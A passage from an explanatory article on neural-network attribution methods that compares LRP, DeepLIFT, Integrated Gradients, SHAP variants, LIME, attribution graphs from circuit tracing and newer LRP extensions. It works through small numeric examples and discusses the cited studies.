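These rules are less arbitrary than they look. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, derive the epsilon rule by approximating a neuron with a straight line through a chosen reference point, setting that point to zero, and requiring relevance to be conserved. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, similarly describe LRP as a linear approximation of each layer. Approximating one layer should be easier than approximating the whole network at once, as the plain gradient does. Attention layers in transformers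 and the gates in recurrent networks need their own rules.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also passes credit down layer by layer, but it divides up the difference from a baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues call the baseline the reference. They run the network on both the reference and the input and record how much each neuron's activation differs between the two. If Δx is the difference for a neuron and C is the part of a later neuron's difference that comes from it, the multiplier is

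m = C / Δx

A multiplier resembles a gradient, except that it covers the whole step from the reference to the input. Multipliers also combine in the same way as gradients. With a layer of neurons yⱼ between input xᵢ and output z,

m(xᵢ → z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ → yⱼ) × m(yⱼ → z)

For a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. For a non-linear function, the Rescale rule calculates the multiplier by dividing the change in the function's output by the change in its input. The most common such function is the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise.

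With s = x₁ + x₂, the example function equals 1 − ReLU(1 − s). Between the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is −1 / −2 = 0.5. The subtractions before and after the ReLU each contribute a factor of −1, and these cancel. Each feature therefore has an overall multiplier of 0.5 and, since it changed by 1, a score of 0.5. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores, but DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass to compute them.

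The Rescale rule can still miss features that cancel each other inside the network. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Rescale gives all the credit to whichever feature is smaller, as Integrated Gradients does. Their alternative, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative changes to each neuron separately. It averages the effect of each change with and without the other, much like a small Shapley calculation, and gives each feature half the credit.

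### One function, two networks

If the features are never negative, ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) is the same function as 1 − ReLU(1 − s). A method with implementation invariance must therefore give the features the same scores whichever expression the network uses.

LRP may give the input features no relevance, depending on how it treats a bias, the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* writes the epsilon rule with a tiny ε and no bias in the denominator. In the first network at (1, 1), the ReLU outputs 0, and the final output of 1 comes entirely from the bias. Under this rule, the ReLU's share of the relevance is 0 / (0 + ε) = 0, so both features get 0 and the relevance disappears.

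In the second network, the two ReLUs output 2 and 1, and the final neuron subtracts the second from the first. Their relevances are therefore 2 and −1. Both features contribute equally to each ReLU, so each feature receives 1 from the first ReLU and −0.5 from the second, for a total of 0.5.

| Method | 1 − ReLU(1 − s) | ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
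| Integrated Gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LRP, bias left out | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LRP, bias included | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Including the bias in the denominator, as Lee and Millan Arias do, gives the two networks the same attributions, but only because LRP then amounts to gradient times input. An active ReLU's output equals the sum of its inputs and bias, so dividing by that sum cancels the activation and leaves the feature's value times the gradient at the input layer. This version of LRP therefore has the saturation problem again.

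DeepLIFT passes this test but fails others. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks that also compute the same function:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

With input (3, 1) and baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. The Rescale rule uses ratios of larger differences, which can depend on how a network breaks the function into steps, whereas gradients depend only on the function.

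Sundararajan and colleagues worry that training could arrive at either of two such networks by chance, and they argue that explanations should not depend on which. They acknowledge that LIME meets this requirement automatically, since it uses only inputs and outputs. The objection is strong if the aim is to explain the function, but weaker if the aim is to explain how a particular network computes it. Higgs and colleagues recommend LRP for roughly this second purpose, as a way to audit what a network has learned to rely on. Two networks can reach the same answer in different ways, and someone debugging one of them may want to know which way it uses. But in the example with s, the scores differ because of how the rule handles a constant, and it is hard to see what someone debugging the network would learn from that.

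### Saturation and noise

Saturation is a fair objection to the gradient and to gradient times input, though it also makes occlusion fail. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were designed largely to avoid this problem. How much saturation matters depends on the network. In one test, Shrikumar and colleagues used each method's scores to choose which pixels to erase when turning one handwritten digit into another. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, so they concluded that saturation is uncommon on those images.

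Gradients can also change abruptly, which makes attribution scores jump. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10. As x passes 10, the output rises gradually from 0, but gradient times input jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10 for x and from 0 to −10 for the bias. DeepLIFT's score for x rises smoothly from 0. The researchers saw the same effect in a network trained on simulated DNA to detect short patterns called motifs. Gradient times input jumped once a stretch of DNA resembled a motif closely enough, then barely distinguished good matches from very good ones, so it sometimes gave weak matches too much credit.

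Lee and Millan Arias list "gradient shattering" among the faults of gradient methods. In a deep network with many ReLUs, gradients at neighbouring inputs can look almost unrelated, so a map of them can look like noise. One remedy is to average or smooth. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a line of inputs, and LRP's gamma rule exists partly to reduce noise. But the line used by Integrated Gradients may pass through off-distribution inputs. Higgs and colleagues warn that even the points between two realistic states of the atmosphere may have no physical meaning.

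Another reply is that the noise may come from the model itself. Meteorologists have long calculated the gradients of physical weather models to see which conditions a forecast depends on, so they can compare a neural network's gradients with these. Higgs and colleagues describe a study of GraphCast, a neural weather model, in which the gradients were numerically exact but overstated the effect of moisture tenfold compared with a conventional model. The gradients also showed a spurious effect at the point of the initial disturbance. Smoothing them would have made the map look better but might have hidden a real defect in the model.

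### Dependence on the rule

LRP's critics can fairly say that by choosing a rule, its users also choose the explanation. In the Lorenz-63 experiment, scores from the epsilon and gamma rules had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, compared with 0.68 for α1β0, even though Higgs and colleagues used α1β0 in only one layer and epsilon in the rest. Many users also mix rules on purpose. The histopathology paper, for example, used the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in its final layer and a rule of the α-β type in the convolutional layers, which process small patches of the image.

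DeepLIFT has the same difficulty. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues got their best results with RevealCancel, and using Rescale in some layers made them worse. On DNA, using RevealCancel in every layer gave noisier results than combining the two rules. They suggest, plausibly, that Rescale ignores weak signals that never activate a neuron, and that in the early layers these are mostly noise. But they could compare the rules because they had inserted the DNA motifs themselves and knew the right answer, which most users of DeepLIFT don't know.

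Defenders reply that the choice of LRP rule should depend on the question being asked. Higgs and colleagues suggest that rules favouring positive contributions suit finding what drove a heatwave, but distort a forecast that depends on a balance between opposing forces. They also explain that each LRP rule implies a reference point, just as Integrated Gradients has a baseline. The basic rule moves all of a neuron's inputs towards zero, while α1β0 moves only those that contributed positively. This makes the choice of rule principled, but hard to explain to users. A doctor can judge whether a black image is a sensible comparison for a scan, but LRP's reference points are set separately for each neuron, so no single image represents them all.

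## The view that the two families are versions of one method

For the function min(1, x₁ + x₂) at the input (1, 1), KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients both give each feature 0.5, while occlusion and the gradient both give 0. Each pair contains one method that queries the model and one that works backward through it. Results like this support a third position, that both families fit a simple function to the model near one input. On this view, scores differ because the methods use different neighbourhoods, baselines and measures of error.

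### Narrowing the neighbourhood

An unweighted linear fit to the four masks of this example gives each feature a score of 0.5. A weighted least-squares fit might give the full mask (1, 1) a weight of 1, the masks (1, 0) and (0, 1) a weight of 0.5 each, and the empty mask (0, 0) a smaller weight q. Each feature then gets a score of 3q / (1 + 5q).

| Weight on (0, 0) | Score of each feature |
|---|---|
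| 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0 |

As the weight on (0, 0) goes to zero, the scores approach 0, the same value as the gradient. The model returns 1 for the other three masks, so a surrogate fitted to those masks alone is flat.

When the neighbourhood of a mask-based surrogate shrinks, the full mask and the masks that drop a single feature dominate the fit, so the scores approach those of occlusion. Occlusion happens to agree with the gradient in this example, but it doesn't always. At the input (0.6, 0.6), removing one feature lowers the output from 1 to 0.6, so occlusion gives each feature 0.4, but the gradient is still 0. Approaching the gradient in general requires altered inputs that move closer to the original, which masks can't produce because they only keep or replace each feature.

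### A LIME variant that matches smoothed gradients

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a version of LIME without masks. C-LIME, or continuous LIME, adds Gaussian noise to the features, queries the model on many noisy copies and fits a linear function to the outputs. SmoothGrad, a backward method, computes the gradient at each noisy copy and takes the average. The paper proves that the two methods have the same expected scores. If the noise in each feature is independent with variance σ², both give feature i

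φᵢ = cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of the input. This is the usual formula for a regression slope, and Stein's lemma, an identity for normal distributions, shows that it also equals the average gradient.

In the two-feature example, each gradient is 1 where x₁ + x₂ is below 1 and 0 where the sum is above 1. SmoothGrad's score is therefore the probability that noise pushes the sum below 1. At (1, 1), the score is 0.24 for σ = 1 and 0.08 for σ = 0.5, and it approaches 0 as σ shrinks. C-LIME converges to the same numbers without computing a gradient.

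The theorem requires continuous features, the same Gaussian noise for both methods, and a linear surrogate. C-LIME also drops LIME's closeness weights, its complexity penalty and the default step that sorts feature values into bins. The result therefore does not cover LIME as people use it on words or superpixels. The model must also be reasonably smooth. A decision tree's output jumps between constant values, so its gradient is 0 wherever it exists. SmoothGrad therefore returns 0, but C-LIME still finds a slope if its samples fall on both sides of a jump.

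The equality also holds only on average, so a finite sample can give different scores. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on small neural networks with 2, 11 and 15 features, and the two sets of scores were close after about 100 samples. Their theoretical guarantees require many more samples. Other things equal, the number required grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the number of features for C-LIME.

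### One formula for eight methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend the argument to eight methods. They define an explanation of the model f at the input x₀ as the surrogate

g* = argmin over g ∈ G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

where G is a set of simple models, here linear ones. The random noise ξ turns x₀ into neighbouring inputs, and the loss ℓ measures how badly the surrogate matches the model there.

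The methods fit a linear function to the model using either squared error, which compares outputs, as in LIME, or gradient matching, which compares gradients. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so its best match to a collection of gradients is their average. Adding Gaussian noise to the input x₀ makes this average SmoothGrad. If the noise instead multiplies the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1, the neighbouring inputs lie on the line from zero to x₀, and the result is Integrated Gradients.

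| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss | Score of each feature in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | gradient matching | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise, σ = 1 | gradient matching | 0.24 |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise, σ = 1 | squared error | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | line from zero to the input | gradient matching | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | the end of that line, next to the input | gradient matching | 0 |
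| LIME | masks weighted by closeness, with 0.1 on (0, 0) | squared error | 0.2 |
| KernelSHAP | masks with Shapley weights | squared error | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | one feature removed at a time | squared error | 0 |

The neighbourhood depends partly on the baseline. Masking and scaling both move features towards zero in this table, but with a different baseline they would move features towards other values.

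The eight methods share a common formula, but some need adjusting to fit it. The formula requires a surrogate that takes the same inputs as the model, and a loss that is zero only when the two match throughout the neighbourhood, though gradient matching allows them to differ by a constant. Han and colleagues concede that LIME breaks the first condition when it uses masks to explain a model with continuous inputs. They fit occlusion to the formula by having the surrogate approximate the drop in the model's output instead of the output itself.

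The paper's experiments give the view better support. The researchers trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They then used each method to explain 100 predictions, once with standard software and once with their own formula, and the two versions gave very similar scores. The methods also fell into two groups, with SmoothGrad and the gradient in the first and LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input in the second. On this network, Integrated Gradients was closer to LIME than to the plain gradient. The groups correspond to the difference between sensitivity and contribution, and the second group contains methods from both families.

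For continuous data, Han and her co-authors recommend the first group because they think an explanation of a linear model should recover the model. The first group returns the model's weights, while the second returns the weights multiplied by the inputs. This test is questionable, since the weights measure sensitivity and many users want to know how much each input contributed to the output.

The paper also proves a "no free lunch" theorem: however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best surrogate for the whole model. If the model is not linear, no linear explanation can be accurate everywhere, so it makes little sense to ask which method is best until the user has chosen a neighbourhood. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that nothing can be learned about a model from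 an explanation without some assumption that the model is simple or stable.

### Integrated Gradients as a Shapley value

Sarpong and Commey note that the formula for Integrated Gradients is the game-theoretic Aumann-Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value from a finite set of players to a continuous population.

For min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), the ordinary Shapley calculation and Integrated Gradients give different scores only because they add the features in steps of different sizes. The Shapley calculation moves each feature from its baseline value to its input value in one step, which gives x₁ a score of 0.5. Suppose we instead divide each feature's change into equal slices, treat every slice as a player, and add up the scores of each feature's slices. The score of x₁ is then 0.67 with two slices per feature and 0.75 with three. With a very large number of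 slices, nearly every random order adds both features at about the same pace, so the inputs stay close to the straight line from baseline to input. The score of x₁ then approaches 1, which is its Integrated Gradients score.

### GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP

GradientSHAP applies Integrated Gradients to many baselines and averages the results:

φᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

Each GradientSHAP sample uses a baseline x′ from a background dataset and a random α between 0 and 1. The method takes the background dataset from Shapley methods such as KernelSHAP, which uses one to fill in missing features, and the gradients from backward-propagation methods. *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP* (Southam, Fan and Li, 2026) applies the method to wind-power forecasts and describes it as a synthesis of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

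The name GradientSHAP is slightly misleading because the method estimates an average of Aumann-Shapley values. These can differ from the ordinary Shapley values that KernelSHAP estimates, for example when the function is min(x₁, x₂).

DeepSHAP also averages over background data, but it uses DeepLIFT's multipliers in place of gradients and estimates ordinary Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey state that it computes these values exactly for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline. That claim seems too strong, since the Rescale rule did not give the Shapley values in the ReLU network for min(x₁, x₂). DeepSHAP is better seen as a fast approximation whose accuracy depends on the network.

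### Five choices instead of one formula

Sarpong and Commey propose a looser scheme. They describe every method by up to five choices:

| Choice | Question it answers | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | KernelSHAP |
| Reference | What is the input compared with? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP |
| Path | What route leads from the baseline to the input? | Integrated Gradients |
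| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as local? | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | What quantity goes back through the network? | LRP, DeepLIFT |

This scheme covers LRP, which Han and colleagues leave out, and it helps locate the cause of disagreements. For example, if two people use Integrated Gradients on the same prediction and get different scores, they should first check whether they used the same baseline. But it is a weaker kind of unification. The survey points out that the scores from LIME, SHAP, DeepLIFT, LRP and Integrated Gradients can all be written as the coefficients of a weighted sum over a mask, but any list of scores can be written that way.

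### Training a surrogate and tracing backward through it

Some recent work combines the two families in one procedure. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, builds a surrogate for part of a language model and then computes attributions backward through it. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks.

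A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens (words or parts of words), and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. A single MLP neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. The researchers therefore trained a "cross-layer transcoder", a network that imitates the MLPs using millions of units, of which only about one or two hundred are active for any one token. Each unit reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises errors in these outputs and too much activity in the units.

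Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers picked prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. The average error in reconstructing the MLP outputs was about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

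To explain the model's output on one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make a local version of the replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise each layer's values, and add a correction for every remaining error. This version matches the original model exactly on that prompt, but only because the corrections force it to, much as KernelSHAP's constraints force its surrogate to match the model's output at the full mask.

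The backward part comes next. For a source unit s and a later unit t, the attribution is

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s → t) is the gradient of t's input with respect to that activation. This is gradient times input, applied between units inside the network. The frozen parts make each of these direct effects linear, so the contributions to a unit's input add up exactly. Together they form an attribution graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the output. Removing minor nodes makes the graph about ten times smaller, at a cost of roughly 20% of the behaviour it explains.

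The model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through units that promote the first letter of each word. It gave "National" very little influence, and the researchers suspect that "National" acted mainly through the attention patterns, which the method does not explain. This omission can be serious. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph connected its answer "B" to the option labelled B, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

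The researchers also checked the graphs by changing units in the original model. The influence of one unit on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the second unit changed when the first was switched off. When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the directions match perfectly. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore useful for forming hypotheses about the original model, but each hypothesis needs to be tested.

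Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) raise a further doubt in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. *Circuit Tracing* found that a transcoder is a better replacement for the MLP than the model's own most active neurons. In openly available models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, after a small trained correction, those neurons matched the original model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Many transcoder units were close copies of single neurons, and the other units did not match the gradients of the original MLP.

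The transcoder is trained to match outputs, which corresponds to the squared-error loss in Han and colleagues' scheme, but the attribution graph depends on the transcoder's gradients. A surrogate can have nearly the right outputs and still have the wrong gradients.

### What the common mathematics leaves out

Two methods with the same expected scores can still differ in the computation and model access they need. C-LIME only needs queries, while SmoothGrad needs gradients. Attribution graphs need the weights and a trained transcoder, so Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) offers a library for models with public weights.

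LRP fits the scheme least well. Han and colleagues exclude both LRP and DeepLIFT because neither is implementation invariant. An approximation of a function must be the same for any two networks that compute that function, but LRP can give such networks different scores. DeepLIFT fits better because it has an explicit baseline and its Rescale rule approaches Integrated Gradients when the input is close to that baseline.

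LRP's epsilon rule reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases, but the gamma and α1β0 rules do not. One can still call LRP an approximation, as Lee and Millan Arias do, but it approximates each neuron around a separate reference point. Two LRP users who disagree about which rule to use therefore can't settle it by agreeing on a neighbourhood of the input.

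## Trees, pipelines and new network architectures

Roughly speaking, approximation methods work on any model, and backward methods work only on neural networks. But backward methods differ a lot in what they require. Integrated Gradients needs gradients, while LRP needs someone to write a propagation rule for every operation in the network.

| What the method needs | Examples | Decision trees | A network feeding a tree | A new kind of network |
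|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | works | works | works |
| Gradients | gradient, Integrated Gradients | fails | fails | works if the operations are differentiable |
| A rule for every operation | LRP, DeepLIFT | needs a special rule | needs a special rule | works once someone has written any missing rules |

Not every approximation method belongs in the first row, since TimeX needs more than queries.

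### Why gradients fail on trees

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and returns the number at the leaf it reaches. Suppose a tree for the pump gives a risk of 0.1 when the temperature is 75 °C or less. Above 75 °C, it gives 0.9 if vibration exceeds 4 mm/s and 0.4 otherwise. For a pump at 80 °C and 5 mm/s, the tree gives a risk of 0.9. Changing the temperature to 79 or 81 °C doesn't change the risk, so the gradient is 0. The tree's output is piecewise constant, meaning it is flat except for jumps at the thresholds.

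Integrated Gradients has the same problem. On the line from normal running (60 °C and 2 mm/s) to the current readings, the gradient is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so both features score 0 even though the risk rose by 0.8. This also happens with random forests and gradient-boosted trees, because they average or add up many trees, and a sum of piecewise constant functions is piecewise constant.

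KernelSHAP does not have this problem. It uses the tree's outputs for the four masks to attribute 0.55 to temperature and 0.25 to vibration, which add up to 0.8.

Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, left out gradient methods mainly because they do not work with Hydra and MultiRocket, two fast time-series classifiers. Hydra slides groups of small filters along a series and counts how often each filter is the closest match in its group. A linear classifier uses these counts, each of which usually stays the same when a reading changes slightly.

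The researchers wanted to find out which parts of the data Hydra relied on, discard the rest, and train slower classifiers on what remained. On artificial series, their method selected over 90% of the relevant time points, while the other selection methods selected at most 33%. On real data, they could discard 80–90% of the data and keep about the same accuracy.

However, Serramazza and colleagues got these results with two methods that don't fit a surrogate: feature ablation, a form of occlusion, and Shapley value sampling, which averages each feature's marginal contribution over random orderings of the features.

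### TreeSHAP

A model with 30 features has over a billion possible masks, so KernelSHAP can query the model on only a sample of them. TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for trees directly from their thresholds and leaf values.

It saves time because many masks lead to the same leaf. For a single baseline, one can work out which features must be present (at their input values) and which must be absent (at their baseline values) for the tree to reach a given leaf. If a features must be present and b must be absent, a leaf with value v adds

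v × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!

to the score of each feature that must be present, and subtracts

v × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

from the score of each feature that must be absent. In the pump's tree, this gives:

| Leaf value | Condition for reaching it | Temperature | Vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | temperature absent | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | temperature present, vibration absent | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | both present | +0.45 | +0.45 |
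| Total | | 0.55 | 0.25 |

TreeSHAP computes KernelSHAP's scores without listing the masks. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as O(TLD²) for T trees with L leaves and depth D. With 100 trees, 64 leaves per tree and a depth of 6, TLD² is about 230,000, however many features the data has. Lundberg and Lee used a similar shortcut for a function that returns the largest of M inputs, reducing the work from about M × 2ᴹ steps to M².

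TreeSHAP gives up generality for this speed, since it works only on trees and requires access to their internal structure. It also does not belong clearly to either family, because it does not fit a surrogate or use gradients.

TreeSHAP's values are exact only for a given way of filling in absent features, and its two versions do this differently. The interventional version takes the absent features' values from a reference dataset, regardless of the values of the features that are present. The path-dependent version follows both branches at any split on an absent feature and weights each branch by its share of the training rows that reached the split.

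Suppose the pump's training data has ten rows. Eight are at 75 °C or less with weak vibration. The other two are hotter, and one of them has strong vibration. If the pump is known to be hotter than 75 °C but its vibration value is absent, the interventional version uses all ten rows and gives strong vibration a probability of one in ten. The path-dependent version has already followed the hot branch, so it uses only the two rows there and gives a probability of one in two.

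| Version | Average output | Temperature | Vibration | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Path-dependent | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions disagree whenever features are correlated.

### Carrying backward methods beyond neural networks

One way to use a backward method on another kind of model is to rewrite that model as a network. K-means clustering, for example, assigns each data point x to the cluster with the nearest centre. The evidence that x belongs to cluster c and not to cluster k is the difference between its squared distances from the two centres:

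‖x − μₖ‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖² = 2(μ_c − μₖ) · x + ‖μₖ‖² − ‖μ_c‖²

The squares of x cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The sums for all rival clusters form a linear layer, and the smallest sum is the evidence against the closest rival. LRP can then pass relevance back through both steps. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a page from one of the groups that invented LRP, lists k-means and support vector machines among the models it covers. The rewritten model gives exactly the same answers as the original, which is an advantage over a surrogate, but someone has to find a suitable rewriting for each type of model.

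Another way is to explain each model in a chain separately and then combine the results. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, extend DeepSHAP to such chains, using DeepLIFT for neural networks, TreeSHAP for trees and exact Shapley values for linear models. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) describes an earlier version and mentions a generalised form of Integrated Gradients with the same aim.

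Suppose a bank's model uses a credit score from another company's model. An applicant scores 700, compared with a baseline of 600, and this difference adds 0.3 to the bank's output, or 0.003 per point. The credit company finds that payment history added 150 points and debt subtracted 50. Multiplying each by 0.003 gives +0.45 for payment history and −0.15 for debt, which add up to 0.3.

In general, with intermediate values m, the score of original feature i is

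φᵢ = Σₘ φᵢ(m) × ψₘ / Δₘ

where Δₘ is the change in m from its baseline value, ψₘ is the score of m in the later model, and φᵢ(m) is the score of feature i in the model that produces m. If every component's scores have completeness, the scores for the whole chain do too.

The rule's weak point is that it divides by Δₘ. If payment history had added 50 points and debt had taken away 50, the credit score would not have changed, and the rule would give both features zero, even though their Shapley values for the whole chain could be far from zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee properties such as implementation invariance. They suggest using it for debugging and for finding leads to investigate, and think that high-stakes decisions may need slower methods with stronger guarantees or models that people can interpret directly.

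In one test of DeepSHAP, a convolutional network extracted features from handwritten digits, and boosted trees used those features to recognise zeros. Removing the 10% of pixels to which DeepSHAP gave the largest scores changed the output more than removing those chosen by LIME or KernelSHAP, and about as much as removing those chosen by a Shapley sampling method. The researchers suspect that KernelSHAP's default settings worsened its results on some digits.

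Chen and colleagues also argue that query-based methods can become unusable when different companies own the models in a chain. KernelSHAP has to run the whole chain on altered inputs, and the bank, the credit company and the fraud-detection company may all refuse to share their models. With DeepSHAP, the bank explains its own model first and sends each company the score for that company's output. Each company then divides its score among its own features and sends the results back, so the models stay private.

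"Model-agnostic" methods do still need some access, but this argument is a little overstated. KernelSHAP does not need copies of the models. The companies could keep them private and let the bank submit altered applicants, though they might not want to answer thousands of queries about made-up people. DeepSHAP also requires the companies to cooperate and to agree on a consistent set of baselines. Chen and colleagues tested all this on a simulated chain, so we don't yet know whether real companies would cooperate.

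### New networks and new rules

Gradients are usually available for a new neural network because its developers needed them for training, but LRP is harder to transfer. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Track Eye Movements Based on Events*, Seth, Naiken and Lin (2025) combined convolutional and recurrent layers in one network and left LRP for future work. LRP implementations existed for each kind of layer, but the team would have had to build one for the combination from scratch.

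Transformers were a bigger obstacle. An attention layer computes O = A · V, where V contains values from the tokens and A contains the attention weights, which determine how much of each value to use. An ordinary layer's weights are fixed after training, but A and V both depend on the input, so the relevance may need to be split between them.

AttnLRP, from 2024, has rules for this. As Lee and Millan Arias restate them, it first divides relevance between the products in proportion to their size, and then divides each product's share equally between the two factors:

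R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ × Rⱼₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε)

Suppose two tokens contribute 1.5 and 0.5 to an output of 2, which has relevance 1. The first token's attention weight and value each receive 0.375 of the relevance, and the second's each receive 0.125.

The attention weights come from a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. With softmax inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ, the rule is

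R(xᵢ) = xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

This rule does not always conserve relevance, so the final scores need not add up to the model's output. For example, if both inputs to the softmax are 1 and their outputs have relevance 0.6 and 0.2, the inputs receive 0.2 and −0.2, which add up to 0 instead of 0.8. This happens because a softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs, and here the inputs are equal.

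Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, needed different rules. It reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running state:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, with output yₜ = Cₜhₜ

The coefficients Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ depend on the current token, so this is another product of two input-dependent quantities. MambaLRP treats the coefficients as constants during the backward pass, which makes the update linear, so the basic LRP rule applies. However, the tokens then get no credit for their effect on the coefficients.

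The software was also slow to support more models. When Lee and Millan Arias described AttnLRP's toolkit, LxT, it supported only Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers, and each model needed its own modified copy of the code.

Even so, this short list covers many models that researchers use. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) applied AttnLRP to five models that answer questions about images, all with language components from the Llama and Qwen families. They passed relevance back through the language component only, so they scored image tokens, not pixels. When they adjusted the model's internal values to increase the relevance of the image tokens, one model's average accuracy at identifying whether an object was in a picture rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. This suggests the scores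 are related to how much the model uses the image, although the adjustment may have helped in other ways.

### DynamicLRP

In December 2025, Lee and Millan Arias released DynamicLRP to try to end this model-by-model work. Developers build new kinds of layer from a fairly small set of operations, such as addition, matrix multiplication and reshaping, and DynamicLRP has rules for 47 of these. It applies them to the computation graph, a record of every operation in the forward pass that deep-learning software keeps to calculate gradients.

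The difficulty is that this record leaves out some values that LRP needs. For an addition c = a + b, the gradients with respect to a and b are always 1, so the software has no reason to store either number. But LRP needs both to divide the relevance. In one simple version of the rule,

Rₐ = R_c × |a| / (|a| + |b|)

so if a is 3 and b is −1, a gets three quarters of the relevance. DynamicLRP recovers the missing values with what its creators call a Promise:

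1. At the addition, it postpones the division of relevance and continues down the graph.
2. It records each operation that it passes, until it reaches one with a stored value.
3. It repeats the recorded operations in the forward direction to recompute a, and does the same for b along the other branch.
4. It divides the relevance and passes each share back through the recorded operations.

Skip connections, which carry a value past several layers and add it back in later, can leave two branches waiting for each other. The algorithm then searches ahead from one branch for the value that branch needs. Lee and Millan Arias prove that, even with this extra work, the running time is at most a constant multiple of that of an ordinary backward pass.

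They checked 15 models, including image classifiers, language models, speech recognisers and Mamba. The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in their graphs, or 99.92%. This percentage is not a very good measure of whether the method works on a given model, because one missing rule can block the path to the input. Of the 25 uncovered operations, 24 were in Mamba-130m, which has 24 layers, so each layer presumably had one. The researchers said these gaps would be easy to fix, and Lee and Millan Arias later reported coverage of 99.99%.

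Even when an operation has a rule, the rule may still give poor scores. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) tested a rule that passes relevance only through positive contributions. The rule conserved the output on VGG-16, an older image classifier, but lost part of it on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer classifier whose internal values can be negative.

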